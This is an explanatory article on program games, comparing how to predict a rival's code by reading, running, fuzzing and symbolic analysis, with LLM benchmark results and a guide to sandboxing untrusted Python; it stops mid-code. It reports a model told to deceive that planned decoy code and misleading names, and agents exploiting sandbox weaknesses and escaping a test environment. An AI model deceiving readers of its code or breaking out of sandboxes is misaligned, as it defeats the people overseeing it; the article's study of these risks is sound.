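# Checking a rival's program by reading, running, fuzzing and symbolic analysis

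## What there is to find out about a rival's program

A program game, also called an open-source game, is a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses its player's move. To do well, a player has to work out what the rival's program will do. In recent experiments the players are large language models, which can read the rival's code, run it, try it on many test inputs or analyse it symbolically. These checks differ in what they can establish, what they miss and what resources they need.

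### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most research on program games builds on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, the reward R. If both defect, each gets 1 point, the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets 5, the temptation T, and the cooperator gets 0, the "sucker" payoff S. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses these payoffs in its experiments with language models. *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner's Dilemma*, a documentation page for Axelrod, a Python library of strategies, lists the same four values as defaults.

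In the one-shot game, the players meet once, and each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. A defector gets 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. Two self-interested players therefore get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

In the iterated game, the same players meet for several rounds and remember what happened, so a strategy is a rule for choosing the next move from the history of play. The best-known rule, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S (6 against 5), so steady cooperation earns more than taking turns at exploiting each other. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) sets out a classic argument for defecting throughout when both players know the number of rounds. Both players defect in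 the last round because no later round depends on it. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't win any later cooperation, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. People rarely play this way except in the final few rounds, but a program that cooperates nine times and defects in the tenth is not unusual.

### Program equilibrium

Critch, Dennis and Russell write program games in ordinary Python in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). A player's program is a function that takes the rival's source code as a string and returns "C" or "D". The outcome is the pair of moves the two functions return when each receives the other's source code.

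A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone. The term comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, although J. V. Howard had published the underlying idea in 1988, along with a BASIC program that could recognise its own text. Tennenholtz's first example cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In Python it would look like this, with `MY_SOURCE` standing for the program's own text:

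```python
def copy_bot(opp_source):
    if opp_source == MY_SOURCE:
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3 points. If one player switches to another program, the remaining copy finds that the texts differ and defects. The new program can then earn 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so the player who switched gets at least 2 points less. This is true however clever the new program is, because the copy compares only the texts. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

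Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects. Tennenholtz proved a general result that covers both cases. Program equilibria can produce any expected payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least what they could secure against opponents trying to minimise their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1 point.

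The exact-copy program compares the rival's code with its own and doesn't predict what the rival will do. Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding one comment to the rival's code is enough to make the exact-copy program defect. A player who wants to cooperate with anything other than a perfect copy has to find out how the other program behaves.

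### Four checks on one short program

Tennenholtz took his trick from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions to carry out and a file to read. Both roles are useful for checking a rival. Take this strategy for a ten-round game, where `history` lists the moves the other player has made so far:

```python
def rival(opp_source, history):
    if len(opp_source) % 1000 == 137:
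        return "D"
    if len(history) == 0:
        return "C"
    if history.count("D") * 2 == 12:
        return "D"
    return history[-1]
```

Reading means working out the program's behaviour from its text, as a programmer does in a code review. A careful reader will recognise tit for tat here, with two exceptions. Each exception has a trigger, a condition on the input that makes the program depart from its usual behaviour. Reading takes little effort and covers the whole file, but it is a poor way to do exact arithmetic. The first trigger fires when the length of the other player's source code leaves a remainder of 137 when divided by 1,000, and hardly anyone can count the characters in their own program by eye.

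Running the rival, also called simulation, settles that point. The player passes in its own source code and an empty history, and the rival returns "D" if the source is 2,137 characters long and "C" if it is 2,138. The run can also leave a trace, a record of the values, branches and errors that occurred. But one run follows only one path through the code, so it doesn't show what the rival would do in round eight after six defections.

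Fuzzing is running a program repeatedly on automatically generated inputs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) dates the word to 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. A fuzzer needs a test for which results count as bad. Security engineers usually look for crashes, but for a rival program the test might be whether it defected against a player who never had. Some fuzzers use only the program's outputs. Others also record coverage, the share of lines, branches or paths run so far, and try to generate inputs that reach the rest.

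Random inputs would quickly expose one of the rival's triggers but could easily miss the other. About one in eighteen nine-move histories chosen by coin flips contains exactly six defections and ends in cooperation, and on those histories the rival visibly departs from tit for tat. Only one source length in a thousand sets off the 137 trigger. A fuzzer that varies the history but always passes in the same source code will hit that trigger every time or never.

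Symbolic execution replaces the inputs with unknowns, here *n* for the length of the source code and *d* for the number of past defections. At every `if`, the analysis splits in two and records what must be true on each side. The conditions recorded along one route make up its path condition. To reach the second `return "D"`, *n* must not leave remainder 137, the history must not be empty, and *d* × 2 must equal 12. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying such a formula or shows that none exist, then returns *d* = 6. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) introduces the method with the same equation.

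The solver can also determine whether this rival ever defects against a player who has never defected. Setting *d* to 0 turns the equation into 0 = 12, which is false, so the equation can't trigger a defection. The last line copies a cooperative move. Only the length trigger remains, so the rival defects first only against source code of the unlucky lengths. This result covers every possible input. Such proofs are easy for an eight-line program, but *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) warns that exhaustive analysis is unlikely to scale beyond small applications, because loops can multiply the paths exponentially and non-linear arithmetic is hard for solvers.

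### Three questions about the rival

Which check makes sense depends on what the player needs to know.

Sometimes the player only needs to know what the rival will do on the live input, the exact input it will receive in the real game. In a one-shot game, that input is the player's own source code. One run on it gives the answer if the rival uses no randomness, finishes, and behaves the same in the test as in the game. (Two programs that each begin by running the other may never finish.) Fuzzing adds nothing here because it tests the rival on other inputs.

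In the iterated game, a rival's program also responds to the history of earlier moves, which does not exist before the match. If both programs are final and deterministic, the player can find that history by running the whole match in advance. The player cannot know the history in advance when picking moves round by round, when either program makes random choices, or when still deciding what to submit. Even then, the number of possible histories can be small. Over ten rounds, a rival can face 1,023 different histories of the other player's moves (one before the first round, two before the second, up to 512 before the tenth). If the rival's program is fast and deterministic, a computer can try them all with the other source code held fixed. Over 100 rounds, the count passes 10<sup>30</sup>, and the player has to sample histories or reason about the code.

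The most demanding question is whether the rival behaves cooperatively on every input. One bad input refutes the claim that it does, but good runs prove it only if they cover every possible input. Checking the claim also requires a definition of "cooperatively". Tit for tat defects on half of all histories, yet most people would call it cooperative, so "never defects first" is usually a better property to test than "always cooperates". The answer can also mislead, since Tennenholtz's program defects on every input except one but cooperates with anyone who submits that one. A player who will meet the rival once, with known code, only needs to know what the rival does on the input it will actually receive.

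### Where the questions arise

Tournaments are the oldest setting. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a random player, and could use only the record of play. In a tournament that also reveals source code, an entrant may know the rules but not the other entries, so the checking tends to focus on unknown inputs.

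Another setting is software acting for different owners. Critch and colleagues mention software systems that can read each other's source code, organisations whose rules run as code, and even companies reading one another's bylaws. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner have in mind language-model agents that negotiate contracts or handle someone's money. If such an agent has access to its own program and the other side's final program, the natural question is the one about the live input.

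Repeated games are harder when players can revise their programs. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, players rewrite their programs after each ten-round match, for ten "meta-rounds" in all. Before writing its next program, a model can inspect the code its opponent used in the previous meta-round, but the opponent may be about to replace that code. Even a flawless analysis is therefore useful evidence of the opponent's habits but does not guarantee what the opponent will do next. The experimenters also told some of the models to use deception where it helped, including in how their code looked. Those models did not substantially outscore their opponents, but a player who relies on reading alone should expect some rivals to write code meant to mislead a reader.

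### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Two theorems limit what can be found out about a rival's program. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to report correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program would eventually stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts this result. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended it to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Two such properties are "cooperates on every input" and "gives the same output as tit for tat on every input".

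For any program *a* and input *i*, one can write a rival that first runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns "C". If *a* stops on *i*, this rival cooperates with everybody. If *a* runs forever, it never makes a move. A checker that judged every possible rival correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same argument applies even if the checker only has to judge rivals on a single live input. Running the rival will confirm cooperation if the run ends, but until then there is no general way to tell whether it will end.

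The theorems rule out a single method that is right about all programs, but they do not make any particular program unknowable. The eight-line rival above has no loops and always stops, and a few lines of reasoning are enough to work out what it does. A checker can also answer "don't know" for some programs and be right about all the rest.

With a time limit of, say, a million steps, you can always find out whether the rival returns C in time on a given input by running it for that many steps. If the rules treat a timeout as a defection, even the question about every input becomes decidable in principle, because a program can read only a limited amount in a million steps and there are finitely many possibilities for the part it reads. In practice there would be far too many to try. Time limits also matter in practice, especially when a language model wrote the rival. Shafique, Miller and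 Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had AI agents rewrite ten standard Linux tools and fuzzed both versions. The AI-written tools were typically at least as reliable as the human-written ones and had fewer memory errors, but they were more likely to hang, for instance in infinite loops.

The designers of a game can also restrict the language that programs are written in. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program in it halts. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) replaces general programs with decision trees whose branches depend on what the other players do. Questions about behaviour then become decidable, but some can still take a long time to answer. Checking whether a set of these trees has any consistent outcome is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on all large cases.

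Critch and colleagues keep general programs and limit the search for proofs instead. One of their programs cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most *k* characters long, that the rival will defect. The search always ends, but it may not find a proof. With *k* = 10, no proof is short enough, so the program cooperates with a rival that always defects and earns 0. With *k* = 1 billion, it finds the proof, defects, and earns 1. Another program defects unless it finds a proof, within the same limit, that the rival will cooperate. No rival can exploit it, but it also defects against cooperative rivals when the proof that they will cooperate is too long.

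## Reading the code first, and how often that is enough

Reading comes first because it takes few resources and can't damage the player's machine, since the rival's code never runs there. For short programs that run briefly, a good language model that reasons carefully predicts the result correctly about nine times in ten. Accuracy drops when a program runs longer, processes a lot of text or depends on a large library.

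### The SPARC benchmark

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well models can predict a program's behavior by reading its code, using programs that play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their benchmark, SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), contains 239 strategies from the Axelrod library. The programs range from 23 to 278 lines and average 76; 154 are deterministic and 85 use randomness. A model gets the source code of one strategy and has to predict whether that strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

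A class name like `TitForTat` gives the answer away, so the researchers also tested two disguised versions of each program. For the masked version they deleted the comments and documentation and gave the classes meaningless names. For the obfuscated version they also replaced the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings. (About 2% of the obfuscated programs still contained traces of the strategy's original name.)

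| Model and prompt | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, step by step | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answer only | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

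OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, did best. It scored 88.0% on masked code, with about 29 wrong answers out of 239, and 84.2% on obfuscated code, with about 38 wrong. Removing the names lowered the scores of most of the larger models by only a few points, though GPT-4.1 Nano's fell by 13. Reasoning made a much bigger difference. Mistral Small scored below 50% when it had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, but about 80% on the original code when it could think step by step first. These percentages would be easier to interpret if the dataset summary included the share of cooperative strategies, because a model that always gave the more common answer would score at least 50%.

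The researchers found the correct answers by running each strategy against the cooperator for ten rounds. So for the 154 deterministic strategies, a single run answers the same question the models answered by reading, and it usually takes well under a second. SPARC is a good measure of how well models read code, but a player who can safely run a deterministic rival has no reason to accept o4-mini's error rate.

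The models were significantly less accurate on the random strategies, and some of that gap may come from labels that depended on chance. The paper describes one ten-round match per strategy and mentions no repeats, so a single match may have decided each label. If so, a strategy that defects with probability 0.1 in each round would have a 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, chance of never defecting and being labelled cooperative. A model that understood the strategy perfectly would predict a defection, and that prediction would be marked wrong 35% of the time. With a defection probability of 0.067 per round, the two labels would be about equally likely.

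Some random strategies behave predictably against a pure cooperator, because they use randomness only to decide whether to forgive a defection, and a pure cooperator never defects. For the others, a player needs to know how likely a defection is, not just whether one is possible in the ten rounds. The player can calculate that likelihood from the code or estimate it by running the program repeatedly.

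SPARC also covers a narrow range of behaviour. A strategy could face 1,023 histories over ten rounds, but the match against a pure cooperator includes only the ten without a defection. A strategy that defects in round eleven counts as cooperative, and so does one that defects forever after its opponent defects once. The people who contributed these strategies to a research library also had no reason to hide what their code does.

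### Longer runs and intermediate values

A yes-or-no answer can be right by luck or for the wrong reason. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026), a benchmark, requires exact values instead. It has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to hard programming-contest problems. The models have no tools, so they can't run anything.

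Each case has four questions. In one case, the program loops over a string of zeros and ones and updates several running totals. The first question is what the program finally outputs for the five-character string 00110, and the answer is 9. The second is the same question for a string of 1,002 characters, and the answer is 251,502. The other two are about the values of three variables during the longer run, first after 501 passes through the loop and then just after the loop finishes.

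GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort scored best. It got 93.0% of final outputs right on the shorter runs and 77.0% on the longer ones. It scored 65.5% on the values inside the loop and 63.5% on those just after it. A quick read by a strong model is much less reliable than a careful one. With reasoning at the provider's minimum setting, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 46.2% on the shorter runs and 7.8% inside the loop. DeepSeek-V4 Pro fell from 63.8% to 8.6% across all four questions when its reasoning was off.

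The worst results came from a routine in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The researchers gave it 30 inputs, which made 120 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 correctly, and the other six model settings answered none correctly. One routine can't represent all library code, but these models couldn't predict what a rival would do from reading its code if it called a library function like this one.

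The longer inputs were harder for the models. Across 2,397 pairs of Python questions with identical code, moving to the longer input turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and only 147 wrong answers into right ones. The design can't isolate whether this happened because models lose track during long runs. A longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce bigger numbers and require a longer answer. The questions about intermediate values add a stopping point and extra code, and they require the answer in a structured format. The researchers had no token counts, so they couldn't tell whether some models ran out of space. They also didn't sort the wrong answers by type of mistake, and each model answered each question only once.

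A small pilot in the same paper hints at the cause. For 12 difficult programs, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct statement of the rule each program follows, such as a recurrence. Over three attempts at each program, the model got 26 of 36 answers right with the rule and 24 without it. When it had to write out its reasoning first, it got 24 right either way. Some of its explanations stated the rule correctly but then made mistakes in arithmetic, tracking values or copying. Understanding a program and executing it accurately seem to be separate skills.

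The number of branches in a program also had no consistent link with errors, so a rival can defeat a reader without tangled code. For example, a one-line checksum over the player's source code is easy to understand but very hard to compute by reading.

### Library code, hidden failures and running time

Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, tested reading on a larger scale. They took 435 examples from real Python projects and gave twelve models up to 500,000 characters of the relevant library code. The models had to predict whether a software test would pass and how much time and memory it would need.

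Most of the models were heavily biased towards predicting a pass. GPT-5.5 was the best at spotting failures, catching 73.5% of them, and 98.7% of the failures it predicted were real. Every other model missed more than half. Bogomolov and Zharov attribute the bias to a tendency to follow what the words in the code suggest instead of its structure. The small effect of obfuscation in SPARC is compatible with this explanation, because removing helpful names is a milder challenge than supplying misleading ones. A reader who expects code to do what it appears to do will tend to miss a defection behind a rare trigger, much as these models missed failing tests.

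Even GPT-5.4, the most accurate model at predicting running time, was typically off by a factor of about four, and nearly all the models guessed too high. A Claude model supervising the experiments kept predicting about 20 minutes, whether a run took seven minutes or two hours. If the game has a time limit, reading the code alone won't reliably show whether the rival's program will meet it.

### Models that learn to predict traces

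Ordinary language models learn mostly from the text of programs. Some researchers have also trained models on traces from real runs, reasoning that a model trained on millions of them should be better at predicting what a program will do without running it.

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables at each line. The model learned from these records to predict which line runs next and what the values are afterwards, given the code and the current values.

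To see what the traces contributed, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models with and without them. The traces raised accuracy from 44.6% to 73.9% on CruxEval, a set of 800 short Python functions whose outputs the model must predict. The models' ability to fix real software bugs hardly changed (18.6% and 18.4%), so the gain was specific to predicting execution.

The full-size model predicts 66.6% of CruxEval outputs correctly when it answers directly. It gets 87.7% right when it writes out a full trace, using 497 tokens on average, and 94.3% right when it reasons in ordinary language, using 1,164.

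The team also tested whether the model could tell if a program would ever stop, which matters when two programs might run each other forever. With reasoning, the model answered correctly about 94% of the time on 115 programs that stop and 115 that don't. Qwen3-32B, which did not have Meta's trace training, did equally well. But the programs were small and self-contained, and infinite loops are much rarer in real software than in this test.

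Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, looked at where Meta's model goes wrong. Some traces run out of tokens because the model writes down the values after every line, but strings are a bigger problem. On CruxEval, strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong predictions. Accuracy on chained string operations fell from 75% for two operations to 25% for five. The model made no errors on chains of five operations on numbers, lists and other kinds of data, though the test had only ten examples of each kind.

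Rahmani blames the way language models split text into tokens. The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when the model encodes "a-.-.b", so the model can fail to find the separator there. This is a problem in program games because a rival may split, search or count the text of the player's source code.

On long runs, the model's typical mistake was to invent a line that wasn't in the program, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps. It was better at updating variables than at keeping its place in the program.

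Two follow-up projects from 2026 address some of these problems. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can jump straight to a chosen line instead of tracing everything before it. The 32-billion-parameter version predicts the next state correctly more than 90% of the time and scores 83.2% on CruxEval outputs. It can also work backwards from a result to an input that might have produced it. A player could use this to look for source code or a history that would lead a rival program to a particular `return "D"`. The model scores 66.5% on CruxEval's backward questions, so the player would still need to test the inputs it suggests.

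In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on plain-English explanations of recorded traces, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for predicting outputs exactly. This raised the Code World Model's accuracy on its own contest solutions from 57.7% to 80.2% on one set of problems and from 68.6% to 86.5% on another. A version trained only to predict outputs was 86.1% accurate on programs by a different model, Qwen3-32B, a test closer to judging a rival's program. The models still struggle with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and the contest programs all fit in a single file.

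Trained predictors like these are most useful when the code can't run, for instance because a part is missing. If the code can run and is deterministic, running it is more reliable than even a predictor with 94% accuracy.

### What to extract before running anything

Reading still has a job to do when the player plans to run the rival, because the code shows which runs would be informative. Take this program, in which `run` is a helper that executes another program and returns its move:

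```python
def rival(opp_source, history):
    if sum(map(ord, opp_source)) % 97 == 0:
        return "D"
    if time.time() % 60 < 1:
        return "D"
    if len(history) == 9 and random.random() < 0.5:
        return "D"
    return run(opp_source, MY_SOURCE, [])
```

The first condition adds up the numerical codes of all the characters in the player's program. The last line determines what the player's program would do against this one in the first round and copies that action.

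| What to look for | In this program | What it means for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs used | All of `opp_source`, but only the length of `history` | Use the exact source code that will play, because changing one character can change the result |
| Randomness | A coin flip in round ten | One run can't settle round ten |
| Clock calls | A defection during one second of every minute | A test and the real game can differ, so control the clock |
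| Nested evaluation | `run` executes the player's program | If the player's program also runs the rival, neither may finish |
| Suspicious branches | A checksum that leaves remainder 0 for about one program in 97 | Compute it for the player's own source code |

Part of the reading can be automated. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used taint analysis, which marks the parameter holding the opponent's code and follows it through assignments, function calls and conditions. If nothing from that parameter can affect the returned move, the player doesn't need to test different source codes. Information can also arrive by other routes, such as global variables, files or environment settings. A trace predictor like Meta's is unreliable for these because its training data left out global variables and effects outside the program.

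A reader checking for randomness needs to search for calls to `random`, not just `import` lines. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, programs could use Python's `random` module but could not contain import statements.

In one of their matches, a language model read its opponent's code in this way. The game was to collect coins on a grid, and the model had instructions to deceive where that helped. It noted that the opponent's previous program was deterministic and ignored the history of play. That program also checked whether the other player's code used "wraparound", which the model dismissed as "a meaningless flag". The model then planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move while looking like a simple rule, with a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move` and a comment describing a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program had neither the decoy nor the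 comment, but it did hide the prediction behind bland names such as `score_after`.

A reader can guard against such tricks by ignoring the names and working backwards from every line that can return "D". For each one, the reader lists the conditions that lead to it and marks any that are hard to evaluate by eye, such as the checksum above. If a marked condition depends only on the player's source code, a single run can show whether it holds.

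## Setting up a safe place to run a stranger's code

By default, a rival's Python program can use every file, password and network connection available to the account that runs it. A player therefore needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach and how much time and memory it can use.

### What a hostile program could do

The most serious risk is theft. The player's machine may hold passwords, keys for paid online services and the program the player is about to submit. A rival program that can read those files and reach the internet can send them to its author. It could also delete or change files, including the match record. It could loop forever, fill the memory or start thousands of processes until the machine stops responding. It could also print text meant to influence the language model that reads the results.

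People face much the same problem when they use coding agents, which are language models that write and run code on someone's computer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and confirms four security flaws in real tools, all since patched. One flaw, in Anthropic's Claude Code, let a malicious project steal access keys before the user had decided whether to trust it. Opening a rival's files in a coding agent can therefore be risky even if the player never asks the agent to run them. The survey also covers a benchmark on which leading models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers deliberately left in sandboxes. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents got out of a test environment.

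### Why filtering Python from the inside fails

The simplest approach is to run the rival inside the player's own Python process and remove dangerous functions such as `open`, which reads and writes files. This is hard to make safe because Python objects contain many links to other objects. A function links to its global variables, and an error report links to the functions that were running when the error occurred. Code can often follow these links from a harmless object to something the player meant to hide, and a single unblocked route is enough for an attack.

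Stinner (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, described giving up on such a filter after three years of work. Attackers first got out by changing the dictionary that holds Python's built-in functions. Stinner blocked the operations they had used, and they found another one. A security challenge in 2013 exposed two more holes in less than a day. One let an attacker read private files a line at a time, because Python's error messages quote the faulty line. The repairs also made the sandbox hard to use, because they banned basic operations such as deleting an entry from a dictionary. Stinner concluded that the whole Python process has to go inside an external sandbox. With a filter, the player has to trust all of Python's own code, including more than 126,000 lines of C.

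Newer restricted interpreters have had similar problems. The one in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents, allows only listed imports and caps the number of operations. The *smolagents documentation* says the interpreter is "not watertight", and public databases of security flaws record two escapes from it in 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120* describes one through modules on the approved list, and OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* describes the other, through the double-underscore attributes that link Python objects together.

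The Python sandbox in n8n, a platform for automating work tasks, had at least three such flaws in 2026. Attackers could escape through string formatting and error handling (NVD's *CVE-2026-0863*) or through built-in objects (NVD's *CVE-2026-27494*), and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) reported another escape in June. The first flaw could give an attacker control of the whole n8n installation if the Python code ran on the main server. Running the code in a separate container limited the attacker to that container.

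Lists of forbidden shell commands also give weak protection. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the method.

A different approach is to write a small interpreter from scratch, with no file or network access unless the player adds it. Monty, a Python interpreter written in Rust, works this way. It starts in about 6 microseconds, according to the podcast Talk Python. Its developer, Pydantic, says it blocks the creation of a trillion-character string before trying to allocate memory for it. But the package's documentation page, *monty 0.0.21* on docs.rs, still labels Monty experimental. A rival may also behave differently in Monty than in the tournament's standard Python, which would make the test misleading.

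### Isolation from outside Python

A program opens files, uses the network and starts other programs through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. External sandboxes either restrict these calls or put something else between the program and the computer's main kernel.

| Method | How it isolates the rival | What it leaves exposed | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
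| Process with a system-call filter (Sandlock) | The kernel refuses forbidden requests | Bugs in the computer's own kernel | About 6 ms |
| Container (Docker) | The rival gets its own view of files, processes and the network | Bugs in the computer's own kernel | About 300 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | An ordinary program handles system calls in the kernel's place | That program and the few kernel calls it makes | 160 to 200 ms |
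| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The rival gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | The software that runs the virtual machine | 69 ms to 1.1 s |
| WebAssembly (Wasmtime) | The rival gets its own block of memory and can call only the functions supplied to it | Those functions and the WebAssembly software | 6 to 188 ms for compiled code, nearly 3 s for Python |

These times come from different tests, so small gaps between rows mean little. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a process sandbox that starts in about 6 milliseconds. The paper benchmarks it against Docker and lists round figures for other systems, including 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, most of the delay in starting a container through Docker comes from Docker itself, which helps explain why a container takes longer to start than a virtual machine.

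Firecracker's reported start-up time depends on which steps are counted. AWS, its developer, advertises less than 125 milliseconds with a minimal kernel. *Nanvix* (2026) reports a median of 1,055 milliseconds from a request to the first reply of a small web server, including the time to start Linux and set up the network. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of an already started machine, cut this to 69 milliseconds. In the same tests gVisor's median was 161 milliseconds, but one start in a hundred took nearly 1.2 seconds or longer. A rival's time limit should therefore exclude sandbox start-up and begin when its code starts running.

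Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues (2025), in *WebAssembly and Unikernels*, found that WebAssembly took 5.6 milliseconds to start a trivial Rust function and 188 milliseconds to start an image-processing one, while Firecracker took about 95 milliseconds for either. A rival's program written in Python also needs a Python interpreter that runs in WebAssembly, and Talk Python puts the start-up time of Pyodide, a popular one, at nearly three seconds. Some WebAssembly configurations are also unsafe. Trovato (2026), in *Technical Advisory*, describes a flaw that let users of n8n's earlier Pyodide sandbox run commands on the host machine.

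*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares the security of five products by checking whether code inside them could reach 14 system features that attackers have used. The code could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in a Firecracker product and 11 in a container product. It could reach 12 in a second virtual-machine product, partly because that product exposed the machine's virtualisation controls.

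The counts don't give a simple ranking, because reaching a feature isn't the same as exploiting it. An attacker who exploits a bug in a virtual machine's own kernel is still inside the virtual machine, while a container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let an attacker reach the host. Settings and updates matter as much as the type of sandbox. One product's default version of Firecracker had not changed for 399 days.

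gVisor or a small virtual machine is the better outer boundary for a stranger's code. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer, because a process sandbox can't protect against bugs in the kernel. gVisor doesn't slow pure computation, so a typical strategy should run at normal speed once it has started. However, according to gVisor's *Security Model*, the host machine is responsible for limiting memory, processor use and network access, so the player has to set those limits separately.

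Start-up time adds up when the player wants to try many inputs. Trying all 1,023 possible histories of a ten-round match takes about five minutes if each needs a new 300-millisecond container, and 18 minutes if each needs a full Firecracker boot. Sandlock can start a program once and copy the running process for each test. It made 1,000 copies in about half a second. Running these copies inside one virtual machine keeps the tests quick and adds a strong outer boundary, provided the copies can't leave files for one another.

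Libraries can take longer to load than the sandbox takes to start. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three common Python packages, for data analysis, machine learning and language processing, each took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds to import when Python had to compile them first. Restoring a snapshot with the package already loaded took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. When the computer first had to download an image containing all three packages, the sandbox took 17.4 seconds to get ready. A game that allows only Python's standard library avoids most of this delay.

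### A procedure for each run

The aim is to control everything that could change the rival's answer and to give it nothing worth stealing.

1. Start from a clean copy of the environment and delete it after the run.
2. Provide only Python, the rival's program and its input, all as read-only files.
3. Turn off the network.
4. Fix the random seed and the clock.
5. Limit processor time, elapsed time, memory, the number of processes and the amount of output.
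6. Collect the result outside the sandbox and accept only a legal move.

Running each test in a new environment keeps the rival's program from saving data in one test and reading it in the next. Nanvix and Readie delete each environment after use. If the program needs to write temporary files, the player can give it a small folder that is deleted with the environment.

Passwords, draft programs and the match record should stay outside the sandbox. On a rented cloud machine, the network block must also cover internal addresses, because some of them supply login credentials. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* advises customers to block access to this kind of address if they use Google's identity service for workloads.

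Python's `random` module generates its sequence from a number called the seed, so a program that uses the same seed and makes the same calls gets the same "random" choices each time. Python also varies the hash values of strings between runs, which can change the order in which a program loops over a set. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to a fixed number removes that variation.

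A fixed seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't show what the rival will do under a different seed. If the rival makes random choices, the player should test it with many seeds and record each one. If the rival reads the time, the player can set the clock to the match's official time, or test several clock settings if the rules don't specify a time.

Python's `resource` module can cap memory, processor time and file size, as *Running Untrusted Python Code* demonstrates. The file-size cap covers printed output only if it goes to a file. If another program reads the output directly, that program has to stop the rival's code after a set number of bytes. Elapsed time needs its own limit because a sleeping program uses almost no processor time.

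The time limit also has to come from outside the rival's process. Stinner removed pysandbox's internal timeout because it couldn't interrupt long calculations in Python's C code. A separate process is easier to stop because the operating system can kill it. Sandlock limits memory by tracking what a program requests through certain system calls. Wang and Zheng say this is enough for buggy code but recommend cgroups, the Linux kernel's system of resource limits, against programs that try to exhaust memory on purpose.

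*Verify Before You Fix* (Gajjar, 2026) describes a security-testing system that runs suspicious code in Docker containers with memory limits and no network, monitors its system calls, and stops each test after 30 to 45 seconds. Most Prisoner's Dilemma strategies need far less time, so a limit of one or two seconds is more practical when there are hundreds of inputs to try.

After the run, a short function outside the sandbox can turn whatever happened into one of five results:

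```python
def parse_result(output, exit_code, timed_out):
    if timed_out:
        return "TIMEOUT"
    if exit_code != 0:
        return "ERROR"
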